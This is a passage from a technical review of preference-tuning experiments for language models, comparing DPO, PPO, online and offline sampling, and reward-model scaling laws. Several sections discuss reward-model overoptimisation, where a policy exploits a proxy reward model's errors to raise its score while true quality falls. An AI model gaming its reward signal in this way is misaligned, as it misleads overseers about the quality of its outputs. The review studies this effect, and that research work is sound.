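| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | Pool of mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 over Tülu 3's pairs is too small to mean much, given how much Tülu 3's SFT runs varied with the random seed. Even parity is striking, because Tülu 3's recipe needs about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels, while the small models need no judge and use about 6% as much computation to generate responses.

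Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs qualification, because it matches the SFT model on average but scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the SFT model's 31.2. DPO raised the SFT model's MATH score to 42.6, possibly because the model was learning from responses better than its own. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence because Llama 3.2 3B and the SFT model score about the same on GSM8K (75.7 and 76.0), yet training on those pairs raised the SFT model's score to 81.5.

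Geng and colleagues then trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the level of the model being tuned, but made little difference beyond it. The two datasets that preferred the 72B model's responses to the 32B or 14B model's made the tuned model worse. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect this does most damage when both responses are much better than what the model writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

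They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Subtracting a worse teacher's direction from a better one's leaves a vector that points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. The useful part of the signal is

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²),

where c and r mark the two teachers and 0 the student. Training helps if this exceeds the noise from errors that the teachers and the student share, which is usually small in high dimensions. With teachers at 0.4 and 0.2, the signal is 0.128 for a student at 0.6 and about 0.02 for a student at 0.95. A student that is already nearly right therefore has much less to gain. A linear classifier is a long way from a language model, so the proof explains how the effect could arise without predicting its size.

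### Whether the two studies conflict

The starting model can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tuned the same checkpoint. One real conflict is over how good a model can become through DPO. Pan and colleagues write that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that nobody should expect a model to end up much better than those responses, but the GSM8K result with Llama pairs is a counterexample.

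Their own mathematics also allows for it. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_c and the rejected ones independently from π_r, they show that the DPO loss is lowest at

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) )^(1/β).

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are careful, as are 40% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's share of careful answers towards 40%. Under the formula with β = 1, careful answers have a weight of 0.5 × (0.4/0.2) = 1 and the others 0.5 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.375, so the careful share rises to about 73%. With β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%, though real training stops well short of that. Pan and colleagues support their ceiling with the special case in which β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, where the formula gives exactly π_c. They report that common values of β lie between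 0.03 and 0.1.

The rest of the disagreement may come from the two groups covering different ranges of response quality. Weak models wrote many of UltraFeedback's responses. If the lower tiers were worse than the SFT model's own responses, the quality of the chosen responses should matter a great deal there under Geng and colleagues' account too. If even the smaller gaps were past the point where results level off, widening them should add little. Nobody can check this from the published figures, because one group measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o.

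The benchmarks also differ. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, where raising the quality of the chosen responses from high to best still added 5.6 points, compared with 1.8 on their five-benchmark average. Training the same model on the weak Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval, about the same as training on the best UltraFeedback pairs, but used more than six times as many prompts.

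Together, the two studies support training a model of this size on pairs in which the chosen response is at least about as good as the model's own and the rejected response is clearly worse. Much stronger chosen responses improved broad benchmark averages only a little more, though they may have helped more on chat benchmarks.

### Pairs from different model families

Labelling the stronger model's response as chosen can make the trained model worse. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, took responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and always labelled Gemma's as chosen. They ran DPO on two older or smaller chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six of the eight benchmark results were lower than those of the untuned models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 14.2% to 10.3%.

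When a reward model labelled the same responses instead, that win rate rose to 20.0%. The fixed rule's labels therefore caused the damage, even though they matched the reward model's on about 70% of pairs. In the delta-learning experiments, GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs, and switching to them lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9.

Style probably explains part of the difference. Gemma and Mistral differ consistently in habits such as emoji use, and a model trained on fixed labels learns those habits along with the quality. Two models from one family share more habits. Huang and Goyal measure this by dividing the reward gap by how much the two texts differ in wording and in the probability the model gives them. Across their datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

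The value of a pair also depends on the model that trains on it. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored UltraFeedback pairs by two signals from the model being tuned: the implicit reward margin, and how much further training on held-out comparisons lowers the loss on the pair. They kept the pairs in the middle range of both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate against its own SFT version on AlpacaEval was 78.4% with all the data, 87.1% with the selected 64% and 61.2% with the discarded pairs. A random 64% gave 75.9%, so using less data did not help in itself. Filtering by GPT-4's scores instead improved Llama 3.1 8B's win rate by 2.7 points but did not improve Qwen3 8B's, so a dataset's advantage on one 8B model may not carry over to another.

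### Tuning in one domain and testing in another

In all these experiments, both the training prompts and the tests were fairly general. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) instead trained and tested on different domains in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. In their main experiment, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested it on summarising news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person.

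After SFT on Reddit summaries, the model won 59.6% of these contests on Reddit and 36.1% on news. DPO raised these win rates to 89.9% and 58.1%. Preference tuning also helped on news, but it helped more on Reddit, so the difference between the domains grew from 23.5 to 31.8 points. GRPO did about as well as DPO on news, winning 58.8%, but much worse on Reddit. Its smaller difference of 3.8 points therefore doesn't show that it was more robust.

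The most effective remedy was synthetic data from the test domain. Summaries of news articles written by Llama 3.3 70B served as the chosen responses, and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. SFT and DPO on this data raised the news win rate to 78.5%, and a tenth of the data was enough to reach 77.1%. The same procedure on Reddit posts gave 62.9%, so most of the gain came from matching the test domain and a smaller part from using a stronger model to write the summaries. SFT alone on the chosen summaries reached 83.4%, higher than with DPO, so training on the comparisons did not help in this case.

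The summaries also became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and 0.07 after either SFT or DPO on the synthetic news data. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", close to the 70B model's own rate. SFT on the synthetic data reduced variety as much as DPO did, so the collapse was due more to the single synthetic source than to DPO. The judge was given one summary at a time, so its verdicts could not account for the repetition.

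A judge can also miss a mismatch in style. Models tuned on answers from an engineering forum seemed to transfer perfectly to a cooking forum. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rates of models tuned only on engineering answers fell by three to four points.

These results cover two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and one direction of transfer per task. On safety prompts, DPO on synthetic data cut OLMo 3 7B's score in the test domain from 95.6% after SFT to 63.1%, but the Llama model's score stayed above 95%.

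### Demonstrations and the gain from later tuning

There is little controlled evidence on demonstration data. Karouzos and colleagues varied the domain and order of the demonstrations, then ran DPO on the same Reddit comparisons each time. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's win rates on news, with those on Reddit in brackets.

| Demonstrations used for SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
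| Reddit | 36.1 (59.6) | 58.1 (89.9) | 22.0 (30.3) |
| News, then Reddit | 56.4 (67.2) | 65.6 (91.9) | 9.2 (24.7) |
| News | 54.9 (66.2) | 56.8 (67.8) | 1.9 (1.6) |

Adding news demonstrations before the Reddit ones more than halved DPO's gain on news but produced the better final model. A large gain from preference tuning can therefore indicate weak demonstrations. The last row is harder to interpret because DPO had almost no effect even on Reddit and the diversity scores hardly changed. The training may have failed to shift the policy under those settings.

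This experiment does not vary the amount or quality of demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues compared runs with and without SFT, which tests only the effect of having demonstrations at all, and Ouyang and colleagues did not extend their comparison of SFT data to preference tuning. Meta's account of Llama 2 is the basis for the claim that a few tens of thousands of good demonstrations are enough and that further money is better spent on comparisons. A direct test would train several SFT models on demonstrations that differ in amount and quality, then give each model the same comparisons and the same tuning effort.

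## Controlled experiments on which responses are sampled for comparison

Sampling new responses during training and having a reward model label them takes more compute than training on a fixed set of preference pairs, but requires no extra human judgements. Two studies from 2024 tested how much the new samples help, and later work found that some models learn more without them.

### Online and offline training from the same comparisons

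*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared an online and an offline method that started with the same data. The data came from four public sets of comparisons: Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and user votes from Chatbot Arena. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the pairs and replaced human judges throughout.

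The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the researchers trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs. The policy then generated two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the labelled pair. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed target.

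In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 comparison, people judged the new samples, which gave the online condition fresh information. Here, the proxy could learn about the golden model's preferences only from the offline pairs. The researchers also tried many settings for the offline method but only one for the online method, which if anything favoured offline training.

They measured how often each policy beat a strong baseline, with the golden model as judge, and plotted this against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often. The best online checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, by a larger margin on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Comparing policies at equal KL does not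 account for the proxy and the roughly 128,000 newly generated pairs that a standard online run also needs.

### Why the online policies did better

The online run covers a wider range of responses, which could explain its lead. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on the same pairs and labels in random order worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. The order matters because each pair originally arrived when the policy was likely to write those responses. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be slightly out of date, as they could be in pipelines like Nemotron 3 Super's, where the machines generating responses could fall one update behind.

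Offline training still fell short of online training when both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy. It improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the responses were far better than the SFT model's own. Pan and colleagues later found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most, but in their main runs the rejected response stayed poor, so their pairs probably differed much more in quality than two samples from one strong policy do.

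A larger contrast was not enough, since pairing an early online checkpoint with the final one also gave poor results. Offline training worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model. It also worked well with the original pairs, whose responses the SFT model had already trained on. But such responses can't be strictly necessary, because Geng and colleagues improved Tülu 3's SFT model using pairs written entirely by other models.

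The researchers also tested whether the proxy's advantage came from classifying pairs more accurately. It classified about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policy's implicit reward peaked at around 70%. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses but classified slightly less than half of the original pairs correctly, so ranking responses is evidently a different skill from writing good ones.

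When SFT on the better response of each pair replaced IPO, online training still did better on most of the datasets but, unlike with IPO, the shuffled pairs worked as well as the online run. This is probably because a good response remains worth imitating later in training, whereas making a bad response less likely achieves little once the policy has stopped writing it. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training only slowly.

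### Where the good responses lie

PPO samples from the current policy and gives poor responses negative coefficients. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested these two features separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using tasks with a known true reward. In one task, shorter responses earned more, so the starting model almost never wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the average in the data, which the model already tended to produce.

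The experiment varied how fresh the samples were. PPO used 64 responses for each gradient step but drew between 64 and 256 at a time. When it drew 64, every step used new samples. When it drew 256, the last of four steps used samples from a policy three updates old. Fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses in the first task but made almost no difference in the second.

The effect on the reward model's score was even larger in a third task, which also rewarded short responses. The researchers had shortened about 95% of the responses in that task's comparison data, so the data was quite unlike the starting model's own output.

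Reusing samples for several steps hurt performance less than training on stale ones. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because of its clipping. Training the model to imitate the best of several samples worked better with two passes than with one, but got worse with many more.

To test the negative coefficients, the researchers compared DPO on fixed pairs with SFT on the chosen responses alone. DPO did much better than SFT on both short-response tasks and about as well on the average-length task. It also outperformed SFT with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where a reward model scored the responses.

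DPO on newly sampled pairs combines both ingredients and gave the best results on the two short-response tasks, ahead of PPO and offline DPO. Tajwar and colleagues caution that it won't always beat PPO.

These results suggest that fresh samples matter most when the policy has to change a lot. But length is unusually easy to change gradually, because some samples are always a little shorter than the rest and each update can reinforce those. By contrast, a model that can't yet solve a kind of problem may produce no samples worth reinforcing.

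### Models that learned more from other models' responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found such cases. They trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the preference pairs contained either UltraFeedback's existing responses or new responses from the model itself. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

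| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

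Llama 3, which Meta had already tuned extensively, always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback, though no round changed its score by more than two points. Zephyr's score depended heavily on the order. It reached 33.3 after a round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own responses, but only 19.2 after two rounds on its own responses.

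Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses and then, once it has learned the basics of the preferences, needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback data added 3.0.

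The pattern fits the explanation, but Llama 3's responses differ from UltraFeedback's in more than variety and quality, and length may matter too. Zephyr's average answer more than doubled in length after one round on UltraFeedback and grew by about half after a round on its own responses. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama 3's only after the correction for length; the uncorrected win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%, respectively.

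Developers could use the researchers' test to choose between training on a model's own responses and training on the existing ones in UltraFeedback. PairRM compares the two sets of responses to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. Across the three models, the test picked the better source from eight of nine starting points. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons at that point, but training on UltraFeedback helped more.

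The test also correctly selected UltraFeedback from every starting point for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, though the differences for Pythia were under a point. Because it measures only which responses the judge prefers, its success is better evidence for the simple advice to train on the better source than for the two-stage theory.

These results need not conflict with those of 2024. Tang and colleagues had trained their SFT model on the same offline responses, so the offline policy had no responses from a stronger model to learn from. UltraFeedback, by contrast, includes responses from models much better than Phi-2 or the untuned Zephyr. Sun and colleagues also collected the model's own responses in two large rounds, whereas the online policies in the earlier work could build on small improvements at every step.

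### A model's own responses against a smaller model's

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) made a similar comparison with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, in seven European languages. The model generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected one. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 fall below that point, so the rule skips the very worst responses, which may be broken.

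For the off-policy version, the researchers repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B. DPO on these responses raised EuroLLM's average benchmark score by at most 1.7 points in any language. The largest gain from DPO on EuroLLM's own responses was 3.6 points, in Italian.

The largest gains exaggerate the difference. The gain of 1.7 points was in Danish, where training on the model's own responses added only 1.1. When the model trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's. The benchmarks mostly test reading, knowledge and grammar, which preference tuning might not be expected to change much. The team also ran chat comparisons, but only for models trained on their own responses.

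Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the source of the responses, rather than their quality, explains the gap. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the only outside source was a model a third of EuroLLM's size. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so aya-3B's 64 responses to each prompt were probably more alike. A fairer test would add responses from an outside model at least as good as EuroLLM.

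They also tried online DPO on Danish, with 16 new responses per prompt. The resulting model scored within 0.2 points of the starting model, while offline DPO on the model's own responses gained about 0.6. The researchers suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases, but treat the result as only suggestive because the experiment covered one language and used a quarter as many responses.

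### How much the preference model contributes

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO uses new responses and trains a separate preference model to label them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the new responses account for less of iterative DPO's advantage than earlier comparisons suggested.

The experiments used Anthropic's comparisons, relabelled by a golden reward model, and policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate preference model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, matched the golden model's probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did. The preference model was also better than the implicit reward at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

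Their method, DP3O, uses this preference model in offline DPO without sampling new responses. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain, whereas DP3O replaces it with a weighted average of the label and the preference model's estimated probability. Suppose that estimate is 0.73 for the chosen response. At the start of training, DPO gives the response a coefficient of 0.5β. If DP3O relies entirely on the estimate, the coefficient is (0.73 − 0.5)β, or 0.23β, as in NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation. With equal weight on the label and the estimate, it is about 0.37β.

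The table shows the average of the larger policy's win rates against the SFT model and against the chosen responses in the data. For the last two columns, the researchers randomly flipped some of the training labels.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

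With the original labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 1.55 hours to train instead of 2.67. The paper's abstract describes its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, which somewhat overstates the result, since half the gap remains. The other half may come from the new responses, or from the way iterative DPO pairs the best of several responses with the worst.

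Noisy labels reversed the ranking. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO lost to the SFT model it started from in more than 80% of comparisons. The preference model's accuracy was then close to chance, but iterative DPO trained on its labels for three rounds as if they were certain. New samples therefore help only if the model labelling them is reasonably accurate.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

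A developer who pays people for labels can generate many responses to a prompt and choose which two to have them compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several ways of choosing the pair. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm selected two of them. A simulated labeller picked the better one, and the reward model was trained on these choices after each batch of 32 prompts.

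Passive exploration samples two responses at random. Active methods choose responses using the reward model trained so far, and the best of them also use its uncertainty. The researchers estimated uncertainty by training ten small reward models, whose predictions tend to differ where the data is uninformative. Infomax selects the pair for which the ten models' predictions of the winner differ most. Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten models at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different second response.

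Suppose some of the ten reward models rank response A first and others rank B first, but they disagree even more about whether C is better than D. Infomax selects C and D for comparison, although neither is likely to be the best. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, which helps find the best response. In the experiments, infomax did very well early but later fell far behind.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000, and the saving grew with the amount of data. It would need 27,000 fewer labels at that level but more computing, because choosing each of 3,000 comparisons from 100 responses requires 300,000 responses, while 30,000 random pairs require 60,000. The extra computing is worthwhile when people do the labelling, but less clearly so when a cheap model does.

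The main limit is that the labeller was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, and the same reward model graded the results. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the method learns that reward model's preferences. The labeller's choices were noisy, and it gave the same pair the same label twice only about 62% of the time. But the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which the ten reward models also assumed.

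People may find the selected pairs harder to compare than the simulation implies, because two responses that could each be the best are often close in quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing comparisons only for how informative they are can produce questions that people struggle to answer. It adds that a batch of comparisons needs variety to avoid redundant questions, and that people can't be kept waiting while a program searches for the ideal pair.

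Dwaracherla and colleagues also never updated the language model. They used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, so it is not yet known how much of the saving would remain when a policy is trained against the reward model and its responses shift from the original ones.

Researchers wrote in 2024 that RLHF systems typically explored passively, and the best-documented production pipelines still use simpler methods. Meta and the Allen Institute got varied pairs by sampling from different models, and Meta also varied the temperature for Llama 2. Anthropic's best-of-n data from 2022 came closer to active exploration, but best-of-n selects responses by the reward model's score, not its uncertainty. None of these developers reports choosing pairs by uncertainty. Companies that publish less about their training may do so, particularly if they still buy many human labels.

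## Controlled experiments on the optimiser

In a fair comparison of optimisers, every method starts from the same model and uses the same preference data and reward model. Each method also gets a similar amount of tuning and a similar number of sampled responses, but most published tests fall short on these last two. Most of the detailed tests date from 2022 to 2024 and use models with no more than 13 billion parameters.

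### PPO and selection with human judges

WebGPT's developers found best-of-64 sampling better than PPO, but they never trained a model on the answers the reward model selected. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm*, calling it expert iteration. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it for PPO, best-of-n sampling and one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

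They also ran the experiment with thirteen simulated annotators in place of the crowdworkers. Each was an OpenAI model with its own prompt, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
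| SFT only | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

With human labels and judges, PPO gained 10.8 points over SFT, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning gained 1.4, which is less than one standard error. Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept about a fifth of the improvement from best-of-1024 sampling. However, this experiment ran only one round, so it never sampled new responses from the improved model, whereas Meta ran several rounds for Llama 2.

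PPO's best checkpoint under simulated labels came after 40 steps of 512 responses, or about 20,000 in total. Best-of-1024 draws that many for every 20 instructions, so PPO did not win by sampling more. Longer responses may have helped it. The average response grew from 278 characters after SFT to 570 with best-of-16 and 637 with PPO, and people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time.

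The choice of labeller could reverse the ranking of PPO and best-of-n sampling. When the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which was far more consistent than people, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. With human labels, best-of-1024 did no better than best-of-16. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make a worse reward model, which a large search can exploit. An experiment with one consistent model as labeller may therefore favour selecting from many samples more than an experiment with people would.

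### How far each method can push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when optimising against a reward model stops helping. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

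Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: R = d · (α − β · log d).

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and they depend on the proxy's size and how much data it had. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO.

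This example uses invented constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.25 for PPO. Best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1.25, when d is 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At the same divergence PPO scores only 1.18, but it keeps improving until it peaks at 1.51, at about 37 nats. Which method scores higher therefore depends on whether they are compared at 6.25 nats, where best-of-n leads, or at their best checkpoints, where PPO does.

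In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at the same proxy score than at the same KL, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. The researchers conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Their best-of-n curve is well supported, because they chose its form from runs with up to 1,000 samples and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

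"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. This result may depend on the experiment's hyperparameters, which were mostly PPO defaults. The quality of the reward model mattered more. Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, while larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores.

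These experiments do not test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The gold model is also from the same language-model family as the proxies, and people may find faults that both miss.

DPO overoptimises too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not prevent overoptimisation.

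*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a newer law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL budget. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments used best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights a policy's responses according to their rewards. The results support the general pattern from 2022 with a much larger gold model, but they are less informative about how PPO compares with DPO in practice.

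### The same 16 samples, with and without a rejected response

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with DPO on newly sampled pairs in *RS-DPO*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 9,000 conversations with SFT, then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. The rejection-sampling baseline ran SFT on the highest-scoring response, while a DPO version used that response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

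DPO on the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring responses did better than SFT on the highest-scoring ones alone, with prompts from both Anthropic's helpfulness data and WebGPT. Both methods used the same samples and the same chosen responses, so this is good evidence that the low-scoring responses were useful for training, as in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments. DPO on the policy's own responses also did better than DPO on the same number of original pairs, whose responses the policy had not written.

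The paper's own method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair of responses whose scores differ by more than a threshold, so 16 responses to one prompt can supply up to 120 pairs. It scored highest, though part of its lead may come from having more pairs.

The same experiment is weaker evidence about PPO. On Anthropic's prompts, PPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning but lost to both forms of DPO on new pairs. On WebGPT's prompts, it did worse than the SFT model on MT-Bench. Khaki and colleagues ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with batches of 64, so it saw at most 12,800 responses, while the selection methods chose from about 165,000 on Anthropic's prompts. To fit PPO into memory, they stored the policy and reward model in 8-bit precision and trained only a small set of added parameters. They trained DPO with the same kind of added parameters but do not mention 8-bit storage for it. GPT-4 judged all the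 results, on 80 conversations and 300 single questions.

### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

By early 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial assistants had been trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether this was because researchers had been running PPO badly. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons and used an outside reward model, GPT-4 and human judges to compare the results.

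| Method | Outside reward model's score | People prefer PPO / tie / prefer this method |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 45 / 26 / 29 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 38 / 29 / 33 |
| PPO | 0.718 | – |

Iterative DPO closed more than 60% of the gap in score between ordinary DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore have come from training on the policy's own responses, as Tang and colleagues' online and offline runs also suggest. People preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only five points. That difference could easily be chance if the human comparison was about the same size as the GPT-4 comparison, which used 100 prompts.

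The outside reward model is not entirely independent of PPO's reward model either. It appears to be the one Khaki and colleagues used, and they list Anthropic's comparisons among its training data. Xu and colleagues trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons. If the two models share errors, exploiting those errors raises PPO's score.

Tuning affected PPO far more on code than on dialogue. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The same three changes raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Even the first version of PPO scored higher on dialogue than iterative DPO, so better tuning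 does not explain PPO's lead there.

Iterative DPO left models of every size worse than SFT on the programming problems, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels. On a harder set of competition problems, ordinary DPO solved none, iterative DPO 3.2%, SFT 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The zero suggests that training had broken the model, and Xu and colleagues saw it produce meaningless code. They used the basic DPO loss, without the extra SFT term that Meta and NVIDIA later added. They also stopped DPO after one pass because it was making the model worse, while PPO made 16 passes over the problems. These results show that PPO can make use of reliable test results that basic DPO cannot, but the two methods performed much more similarly on preferences.

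The starting model also affected DPO's results. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. More SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised the figure to 71.8%. PPO reached at least 99.5% from either starting model. Iterative DPO eventually matched PPO's safety rate, but its answers scored much lower on helpfulness.

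### Gains from the algorithm and gains from the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of the optimiser and the data on the same 11 benchmarks. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. For each dataset of preference pairs, they ran DPO directly on the pairs and PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs. Every dataset had 60,908 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465.

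| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
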